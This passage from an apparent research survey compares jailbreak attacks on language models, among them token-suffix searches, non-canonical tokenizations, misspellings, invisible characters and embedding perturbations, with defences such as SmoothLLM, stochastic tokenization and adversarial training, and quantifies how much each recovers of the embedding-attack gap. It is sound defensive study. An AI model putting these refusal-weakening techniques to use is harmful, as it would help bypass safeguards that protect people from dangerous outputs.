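Voting strengthens whichever response is already more common. If a model refuses each of ten altered copies independently with probability 0.7, it refuses at least six of them 85% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, it does so only 17% of the time. Since character edits can themselves weaken refusals, SmoothLLM may lower the probability from the first value towards the second. Li, Wu and Liu tested 50 requests with ten copies each and changed 10% of the characters. Llama refused most of the copies for 88% of the requests, but Qwen-2.5 did so for only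 50%.

Their main test also shows how much the reported benefit depends on the denominator. They applied SmoothLLM only to requests that the model had refused in their original form. If the model refused n of 200 requests and s attacks on those n succeed, the success rate can be reported as s/n, as in the SmoothLLM paper, or as (200 − n + s)/200, which counts the other requests as successes.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM: share of initially refused requests | SmoothLLM: share of all 200 |
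|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 10 of 180 (5.6%) | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 21 of 104 (20.2%) | 58.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% | 24 of 143 (16.8%) | 40.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% | 9 of 168 (5.4%) | 20.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% | 8 of 179 (4.5%) | 14.5% |

Li, Wu and Liu prefer the last column because users would receive the model's answers to requests it never refused. But on four of the five models, this rate is higher than the rate with no defence. On Mistral, the calculation counts 96 unrefused requests as successes, although the judge found only 70 harmful answers to the 200 requests when Mistral had no defence. So many of the 96 answers were probably harmless. The share of initially refused requests has the opposite fault, because it leaves out requests that the model answers readily. A fair comparison would apply SmoothLLM to all 200 requests and have the same judge grade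 every reply.

In 2023, Jain and colleagues also tested a defence that randomly splits tokens into smaller ones. They called it "retokenization", although it moves the input away from the canonical tokenization instead of restoring it. Random splitting can disrupt a suffix optimized for particular tokens. However, Geh and colleagues later found with one harmful request that random tokenizations tended to weaken refusals even without a suffix, so the defence could make plain harmful requests more likely to succeed.

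### Training on many tokenizations

Stochastic tokenization tries to make the model itself less sensitive. During training, the model receives randomly chosen tokenizations of each text. Steger and colleagues compare three ways to choose them:

- StochasTok, an existing method, repeatedly picks a token and splits it into two smaller tokens. It can't produce [re, vol, ution] from the single token "revolution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, because it would have to pass through one of them.
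- StochasTok-Uni first chooses how many times to split each canonical token and then picks evenly among all the ways to do so. It can therefore produce [re, vol, ution].
- Uniform-K picks evenly among all tokenizations of the whole text at a chosen distance. Unlike the other two, it can move a canonical boundary and turn [p, enguin] into [peng, uin].

After Llama-1b was fine-tuned on canonically tokenized spelling questions, uniformly random tokenizations lowered its accuracy by 29.8 points. When the training text had about one split for every ten tokens, accuracy fell by 11.7 points with StochasTok, 8.8 with StochasTok-Uni and 4.8 with Uniform-K. Accuracy on canonically tokenized questions stayed at about 94% in every case.

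The model trained with Uniform-K also kept 69.6% accuracy against a search for the worst tokenization that started from the canonical one, compared with 6.1% after canonical training. In a further experiment, training on a wider range of tokenizations helped mainly against stronger searches, which took larger steps or started from a random tokenization. Sampling more evenly from the same range brought no significant improvement, so the variety of the training examples seems to matter more than their exact distribution.

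Random tokenizations reduce performance more when they are used in pretraining. Steger and colleagues trained a model with 50 million parameters from scratch, with one split for every two tokens. Its perplexity on canonical text was 53.1, compared with 29.8 for a model trained only on canonical text, and its accuracy on a set of easy science questions was 33.0%, compared with 37.8%. This is partly because the model also learned to predict non-canonical text. Fine-tuning can avoid this by changing the tokenization of only the questions and keeping the answers canonical.

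This training could also help with misspellings, which retokenization cannot remove, but the evidence is mixed. Random pretraining raised the small model's accuracy from 29.3% to 41.5% on questions with keyboard errors, but lowered it from 58.5% to 41.5% on questions with contractions. Judging from the percentages, each set probably had only 41 questions, so these changes would be five more correct answers and seven fewer.

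Steger and colleagues tested only question answering, not open-ended generation or refusals, so the 69.6% is not direct evidence about jailbreaks. Applying stochastic tokenization equally to harmful and harmless examples might avoid the general rise in refusals that followed fine-tuning on broken-up harmful prompts.

### Proofs for a limited number of edits

A failed attack doesn't prove that a defence works. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. For character edits, the limit is usually an edit distance k. Testing every string within that distance is practical only for very small k. If each of the 60 characters in a request and the 61 gaps around them can receive one of 26 letters or nothing, there are 3,267 trial edits and about ten million sequences of two edits.

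One way to get a proof is to delete characters at random before a classifier reads the text. Suppose the program deletes each character with probability δ. Let g(x) be the probability that the classifier flags what remains of x. If y differs from x by k replaced characters, the program deletes all of these with probability δᵏ, and then x and y leave exactly the same distribution of texts. The two probabilities can therefore differ only in the remaining cases, which gives

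g(y) ≥ g(x) − (1 − δᵏ).

The same lower bound holds for any mixture of at most k insertions, deletions and replacements. If g(x) = 0.99 and the program deletes 90% of the characters, the bound for six edits is 0.52, so the classifier would still flag most random versions of y. For seven edits it is 0.47, which no longer guarantees a majority. But a 60-character request would have only about six characters left, too few for any classifier to recognize it reliably. Deleting fewer characters makes the text easier to read but weakens the guarantee. If the program deletes half of them, the bound doesn't guarantee a majority even for one edit.

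Such a proof also covers only the classifier's decision to flag the text. It doesn't guarantee that a chat model will give a safe answer or that the classifier won't flag harmless requests.

### Reading bytes

A model whose vocabulary has exactly one token for each byte can encode a string in only one way. It encodes "penguin" as seven tokens, so T("penguin") has one member. Inserting a space adds an eighth token and leaves the other seven unchanged, whereas with a subword tokenizer it may change every token in the word.

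Attackers can still edit the string, for example by replacing a Latin "e" with the Cyrillic letter, which takes two bytes instead of one, or by inserting a zero-width space, which adds three. HotFlip showed in 2017 that an attacker can mislead a character-level classifier. A byte-level model whose refusal training contained only clean text could also fail to refuse misspelled requests, although each misspelling would change its input less than it would change a subword model's.

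Byte-level models also process longer inputs. If subword tokens average four bytes, using single bytes instead makes the sequence four times as long, and standard attention then compares 16 times as many pairs of positions. Some designs reduce this computation by grouping bytes inside the model, but an edit may also change the groups. Li, Wu and Liu expect models without a tokenizer to reduce the damage from broken-up words, but they tested only models that use subword tokens.

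## How much of the embedding-attack gap these inputs recover

Before paying for any of these defences, a developer would want to know how much unusual inputs add to what an attacker can already do with ordinary tokens. The recovered share expresses this as a fraction of the embedding-attack gap. Let E be the success of an embedding attack, T that of a token-substitution attack, and M that of an intermediate attack, such as a tokenization search or a set of misspellings. Then

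recovered share = (M − T) / (E − T).

If token substitution succeeds on 20% of requests, an embedding attack on 80% and misspellings on 35%, the misspellings recover 15 points of the 60-point gap, or 25%. The share is negative if the intermediate attack does worse than token substitution. All three success rates must come from the same model, requests and judge. The share is useless when the embedding attack and token substitution have nearly equal success rates, because there is almost no gap to recover.

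### Four parts of the gap

An embedding attack can beat a token attack for several reasons, and unusual inputs can help with only some of them. Suppose one knew the best success that any attacker could reach with each kind of input: A with any vectors, B with any token IDs, C with any text, and D with the unaltered request plus an ordinary suffix of limited length. T is what a real search for such a suffix achieves. The full gap is then

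A − T = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D) + (D − T).

| Part | Source of the difference | What could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| A − B | Vectors that match no token | Nothing made of tokens |
| B − C | Token sequences that no text produces | Non-canonical tokenizations |
| C − D | Unusual text | Misspellings, inserted spaces, invisible and look-alike characters |
| D − T | Failures of the search | A better search over ordinary suffixes |

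Nobody can measure A, B, C or D directly, because every real search may miss the best input. The search that produces E may miss it too, so E can be lower than A. The split still helps interpret experiments. For example, if a tokenization search beats GCG, the gain could come from B − C or from a large D − T that GCG left.

Some evidence suggests that the first part is substantial. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* describes a single added vector that keeps a model from finishing its reasoning. With it, the model reached the 4,000-token limit on all of the first 50 problems in a school mathematics test, compared with 2% without it. Rounding the vector to the nearest token cancelled the effect, and neither adding random noise during the search nor rounding repeatedly along the way fully solved the problem. A better search for tokens might still have worked,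 and the attack concerned endless reasoning, not refusals.

### What embedding attacks achieve

The early results suggested that E was close to 1. Schwinn and colleagues (2024) reported success on 100% of requests for nearly every model and number of added vectors they tried, and the lowest figure was 99.4%, on Vicuna with one added vector. But this measure is cumulative, because they generated responses repeatedly while optimizing the vectors and counted a request as a success if any response contained no refusal phrase. When they counted only the first response that began with the desired opening, success on Llama 2 fell to 68.5% in one setting.

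The cited success rate for GCG on Llama 2 is 56.0%. The gap is therefore 44 points by the cumulative measure and 12.5 by the stricter one, before accounting for the two attacks' different budgets.

Embedding attacks also need less computation. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compares attacks that try to recover knowledge that developers have removed from a model. GCG used 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes and 10 to 50 backward passes, which compute gradients. The embedding attack used 600 of each. So even where a token attack eventually succeeds as often, an embedding attack may still need much less computation.

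*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (April 2026) provides the most useful comparison so far. Its attack, PEO, shifts the prompt's embedding vectors but keeps the shifts small by penalizing the squared distance from their original values. On every model tested, each shifted vector stayed closer to its original token than to any other.

They compared PEO with three other attacks: Schwinn and colleagues' method of adding vectors, *nanoGCG*, and BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time while keeping several promising versions. A response counted as harmful only if both OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged it harmful. Each cell gives the success rate on the 520 AdvBench requests, then on 320 HarmBench requests.

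| Model | PEO | Added vectors | nanoGCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 78.7% / 49.7% | 46.2% / 33.4% | 29.0% / 21.9% | 24.6% / 43.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 71.7% / 45.6% | 49.2% / 39.4% | 37.5% / 26.3% | 5.6% / 8.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7% / 37.5% | 18.3% / 24.1% | 8.5% / 6.9% | 4.6% / 12.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.6% / 50.0% | 18.1% / 16.9% | 23.5% / 19.4% | 15.2% / 16.9% |

On AdvBench, PEO beat the better of the two token attacks by 34 to 64 points. On HarmBench the gap was 6 to 31 points, with the smallest on Vicuna, where BEAST did almost as well. The gap therefore depends a great deal on the requests.

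The gap also depends on which embedding attack supplies E. On Llama 3.2, the older method of adding vectors did worse than *nanoGCG* on both sets of requests, so the gap would be negative. It failed to find vectors that led to a useful answer, even though 82.7% of its AdvBench responses on this model contained no refusal phrase.

PEO had up to four attempts, while the other three attacks had one each, an advantage unrelated to embeddings. Whenever an attempt ended in a stock refusal, PEO started again with a different target opening. After its first attempt, 47.7% of responses on Vicuna and 21.7% on Llama 2 contained no refusal phrase, compared with 81.4% and 55.4% for the token attack, *nanoGCG*. This measure is cruder than the two judges' verdicts, but the paper doesn't report those after each attempt, so one can't tell how much of the gap would remain if every attack had one target.

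Even with four attempts, PEO failed on 21% to 28% of AdvBench requests and at least half of HarmBench requests. It failed on all four models for about 36% of HarmBench requests and 4.6% of AdvBench requests. An E of 1 is therefore too high for this attack under this judge, though a stronger attack might come closer to 1.

### A calculation for three small models

No published study appears to have run an embedding attack, a token-substitution attack, a tokenization search and character edits on the same model with the same judge. Most of the software needed for this comparison exists. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing models against jailbreaks, includes GCG, Best-of-N and an embedding attack, but no tokenization search. Outside researchers can't measure E for the hosted models on which Best-of-N did so well, because the interfaces don't accept vectors.

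The closest substitute uses the AdvBench scores from Geh and colleagues. They ran no embedding attack, so the simplest assumption is that one would reach the maximum StrongREJECT score, E = 1. They also do not report the recovered shares below, which are calculated here from their scores.

On Llama 3, GCG scored 0.073 and the tokenization search 0.275:

(0.275 − 0.073) / (1 − 0.073) ≈ 22%.

On OLMo 2, GCG is a poor baseline. It scored only 0.044, while FFA, which puts the request into misleading templates, scored 0.447. A stricter calculation takes T from the best attack that leaves the tokenization alone, even if it is not a token-substitution attack in the narrow sense, and M from the best attack that changes it. On OLMo 2, the best attack that changes the tokenization is the search combined with AutoDAN:

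(0.670 − 0.447) / (1 − 0.447) ≈ 40%.

With GCG as the baseline, the same combined attack would recover 65% of the gap. The tokenization search alone scored 0.214, which is a recovery of −42% with FFA as the baseline. The model and requests are the same in each case, so a recovered share means little without naming the attacks used to calculate it.

On Gemma 2, AutoDAN scored 0.429 by itself and 0.390 with the altered tokenization, so on average the tokenization recovered none of the gap. An attacker who can use both would keep the better one, so by this measure the tokenization has zero practical value rather than negative value. The averages could still hide a small gain if the tokenization search succeeded on a few requests that AutoDAN couldn't break, because an attacker who tried both would then do better than with AutoDAN alone. Checking this would require scores for each request.

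The same rule can be applied to the other requests and judges in the study, again with the maximum of each scale as E:

| Requests and measure | Llama 3 (1B) | OLMo 2 (7B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, StrongREJECT | 22% | 40% | −7% |
| Malicious, StrongREJECT | 30% | 38% | 3% |
| MasterKey, StrongREJECT | 25% | 31% | 8% |
| AdvBench, responses rated 5 out of 5 | 18% | 41% | −12% |
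| AdvBench, mean rating from 1 to 5 | 36% | 34% | −9% |

Non-canonical tokenization recovers between about a fifth and two fifths of the assumed gap on Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and almost none on Gemma 2. The last two rows use the same responses and the same grader, but averaging the ratings instead of counting only the highest ones doubles the result for Llama 3 from 18% to 36%. The search apparently turned many refusals into partly harmful answers as well as fully harmful ones.

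The assumption about E matters more. Lowering E shrinks the gap but leaves the gain M − T unchanged, so any positive share rises. If an embedding attack reached only 0.75, roughly PEO's success rate on AdvBench, the shares would be 30% on Llama 3 and 74% on OLMo 2. A value below 1 is plausible, because an answer gets full marks on StrongREJECT only if it is entirely specific and convincing, and few attacks produce such answers every time. But PEO's rate comes from other models and judges, so 0.75 is only an illustration.

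A stronger token attack, by contrast, reduces the share whenever M is below E, because raising T lowers the numerator and the denominator by the same amount. If a longer search had raised GCG's score on Llama 3 from 0.073 to 0.15, the share would be 15% instead of 22%, and at 0.275 it would be zero.

Invisible suffixes made of variation selectors are an extreme case. They succeeded 98% of the time on Llama 2, which, with E = 100%, would recover 96% of the gap above GCG's published 54%. But two newer token attacks have reached 100% on the same model, which leaves no gap to recover. The set-ups differed, so neither figure is reliable, but the choice of baseline clearly affects the result more than any property of the characters does.

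### Search budgets

GCG and similar attacks normally use nearly all their computation to find a prompt, then generate one response from the model. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) treats the attack as dividing a fixed compute budget between more optimization steps and more responses to the prompts found so far.

The compute needed for a forward pass is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If a candidate prompt has 60 tokens, the target opening has 20, and a full response has 256, then testing one candidate means processing 80 tokens. Generating one response means processing 316, only about four times as many. The compute used to test the 128,000 candidates in a default *nanoGCG* run would then be enough to generate about 32,000 responses.

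Beyer and colleagues tested five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests and the StrongREJECT judge. Sampling several responses instead of one raised success by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation, and sometimes achieved the same success with a hundredth of the computation. They also found that many common optimization strategies had little effect on how harmful the responses were. Part of the apparent weakness of token attacks therefore comes from sampling only one response.

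This affects the calculation above less than it might, because Geh and colleagues drew 32 responses for every attack and averaged the scores. But if M came from Best-of-N and T from a single GCG response, the recovered share would mostly reflect the difference in the number of attempts.

The search objective can also be improved. GCG raises the probability of a fixed opening, even if the model would naturally comply in other words. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) instead scores prompts by the responses they produce. Each step takes 9.4 times as much computation as an ordinary GCG step, but the attack achieves a better tradeoff between success and running time. GCG's score is therefore a lower bound on what token substitution can do, and recovered shares that use it as T are probably too high.

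The tokenization search was also limited, so a better search would raise both M and T, and we can't know in advance which would rise more.

### Judges and unreachable tokens

The scoring method can reverse the gap. On Vicuna, *nanoGCG* scored 81% and PEO 71% when the researchers counted AdvBench responses without a refusal phrase, but *nanoGCG* scored 29% and PEO 79% when the two models judged the content. Searching for phrases made errors in both directions. Across all tests, 32% of the responses to *nanoGCG* contained no refusal phrase but were harmless according to both judges. Some repeated a fragment hundreds of times, some refused in Chinese, and some turned the request into a film scene. With PEO, the opposite error was more common: 22% of the responses contained a phrase from the list, often in a warning about the law, although both judges considered them harmful.

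Phrase matching therefore made the token attack look better and the embedding attack look worse. Using it to measure E and T would understate the gap, so any gain from unusual inputs would seem to recover too much of it. Counting flips of the first token as successes would inflate M directly, since a judge found fewer than a fifth of the replies after such flips fully harmful.

Some token attacks also contain unreachable sequences that the round-trip test misses. Many programs apply the test only to the suffix, but BPE can merge tokens across the boundary between the request and the suffix. With the toy tokenizer, suppose a request ends in the token [h] and the suffix is [ug, s]. The suffix passes the test because "ugs" is encoded as [ug, s]. But when the two are joined, the tokenizer encodes "hugs" as [hug, s], so the model receives a sequence the search never tested.

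*AdversariaLLM* avoids this by encoding the whole conversation at once. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates, this check caught 2% more unreachable sequences than earlier programs did. Such sequences turned up in 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the old check were unreachable.

The toolbox also corrects errors in spacing and in the markers that end a turn. Together, these changes raised GCG's success by up to 28% on some models. The filter alone probably doesn't explain so large a gain, because it only removes candidates from the search. But the result means that a careless implementation can make T too low even when the model, the requests and the attack stay the same. The software that generates the responses can have the same effect. When Llama 3.1 8B processed several prompts together, the standard program reproduced the response a prompt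 got on its own only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the corrected version.

Geh and colleagues' tests and the PEO comparison used only models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. PEO's success rate on AdvBench varied by only 7 points between models, while *nanoGCG*'s varied by 29. If further safety training mostly lowers T, the gap will widen, and the recovered share will depend on whether the training also lowers M, which no one has measured on a large model.

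### A new weakness or an unsearched region

GCG searches over suffixes, while a tokenization search tries only other ways to split the request into tokens. If the tokenization search does better, refusals may be weaker for those alternative tokenizations, or effective suffixes may also exist that GCG failed to find.

If random inputs from a region often succeed, the region itself is a weak point, whereas if only carefully chosen ones do, the result depends mainly on the search. By this test, misspellings are a weak region. Non-canonical tokenizations are too, though the evidence for them comes from a single harmful request. Variation selectors look different on Llama 3.1, where only optimized suffixes worked.

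In the combined attacks, altering the tokenization nearly tripled AutoDAN's score on OLMo 2. This is further evidence that the tokenization weakens the refusal in a way that AutoDAN's text does not, because it should add little to a strong attack if it only did what a better suffix could have done. A much better search for text might still have reached the same score.

So tokenization probably gives an attacker something that GCG's region lacks, at least on OLMo 2, but that doesn't make it a separate cause of failure. If a refusal depends on a narrow margin, a strange suffix, a split word or a shifted vector could each exploit that same weakness. PEO supports this possibility because it stops the model from refusing without using unusual text. Its vectors stay closer to the original tokens than to any others, so the model receives no misspellings, unusual splits or extra characters. But PEO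 optimizes its shifts to do as much harm as possible, while random tokenizations weaken refusals without any optimization.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompts that exploit one model from prompts that work because harmful answers naturally follow them in ordinary text. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B and sent the successful prompts to five other models. Prompts from GCG and Best-of-N transferred much less often than fluent prompts that another language model had written. By this test, a successful misspelling is more like an optimized suffix than an ordinary rewording. It seems to exploit some detail of how one model processes the text, although an attacker can find another misspelling that works on the next model by trying again.

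### Training against embedding perturbations

If all these attacks exploit one weakness, training a model to resist shifted vectors should also protect it against unusual tokenizations and misspellings. Xhonneux and colleagues introduced such a method in 2024, called continuous adversarial training. As Hu and colleagues describe it, training has an inner and an outer step. The inner step looks for a shift δ of the prompt's vectors x that increases

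log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ).

The outer step then changes the model's weights to reduce the same quantity. A further term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to what they were before. The method uses vectors because optimizing them takes much less compute than optimizing tokens.

Adding δ to a prompt changes the values of its vectors but not their number. In Llama 3, the canonical [p, enguin] and the alternative [peng, uin] both have two vectors, so some shift turns one into the other. No shift can turn either into [p, e, n, g, u, i, n], which has seven. Most misspellings and inserted spaces also change the number of tokens. Resistance to every possible δ would therefore not guarantee resistance to most of the inputs an attacker would use.

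In practice the training doesn't try every δ either. Hu and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the shift, but the search still takes a limited number of steps. PEO's results suggest that the search can often succeed without coming near another token. A model could then learn to refuse everywhere close to each original token and still respond differently to [peng, uin].

Tests with token attacks support this caution. *MixAT* (2025) reports that training only on continuous perturbations, or only on a limited set of discrete attacks, made it harder for models to generalize, and that training on a mixture of the two made them considerably more robust. If continuous perturbations had covered the space around a prompt, adding discrete attacks should have made little difference.

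Hu and colleagues point out that a model trained this way may refuse a request with an optimized suffix but still answer the same request in the past tense or in another language, neither of which requires strange tokens. They argue that the training protects against prompts similar to those in its dataset, but that the dataset contains too few of the ways people phrase harmful requests. To add more, they use a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to fit a given answer, to write 1,000 variants for each harmful behaviour. They then apply continuous adversarial training to the 16 most effective variants for each behaviour, 1,600 prompts in all.

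They also show that if the loss never exceeds B in size, and the total variation distance between generated and natural prompts is at most ε on average, then the risk measured on the generated prompts is within 2Bε of the true risk. (Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) This bound concerns natural language, in which non-canonical tokenizations practically never occur. A model could have a very low average risk over all natural prompts and still fail on nearly every member of T(x), because those failures would add almost nothing to the average.

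Hu and colleagues include Best-of-N in their experiments, which therefore come closest to testing whether this kind of training helps against misspellings. They report that their method considerably outperforms earlier ones across a set of attacks that also includes GCG, which suggests that some of the protection carries over to character edits. But the method also changes the training prompts, so its advantage over earlier methods is weak evidence of what the perturbations contribute.

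There appears to be no published test of an adversarially trained language model on non-canonical tokenizations. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tests its models with six attacks. Four add a 20-token suffix and two rewrite the prompt, but none edits characters. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test whether adversarial training for language models transfers from one kind of attack to another.

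A positive result would favour a continuous theory of vulnerability, in which a modest shift in the model's internal state is enough to reverse a refusal, whatever causes the shift. Training on shifted vectors includes no misspelled words or unusual splits, so the model could not have learned those cases individually. The researchers would still have to show that the model answers harmless requests written in the same unusual forms. Otherwise, it might simply refuse more often, as several models did after training on broken-up harmful prompts.

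A negative result would be harder to interpret. It could mean that models need examples of unusual text in their refusal training, or that the continuous theory is right but the training explored only small shifts at a fixed number of positions. To separate these explanations, the researchers could test tokenizations that keep the number of tokens the same, such as [peng, uin], and then ones that change it. If the trained model resisted only the first kind, the limits of the training would be the more likely explanation.
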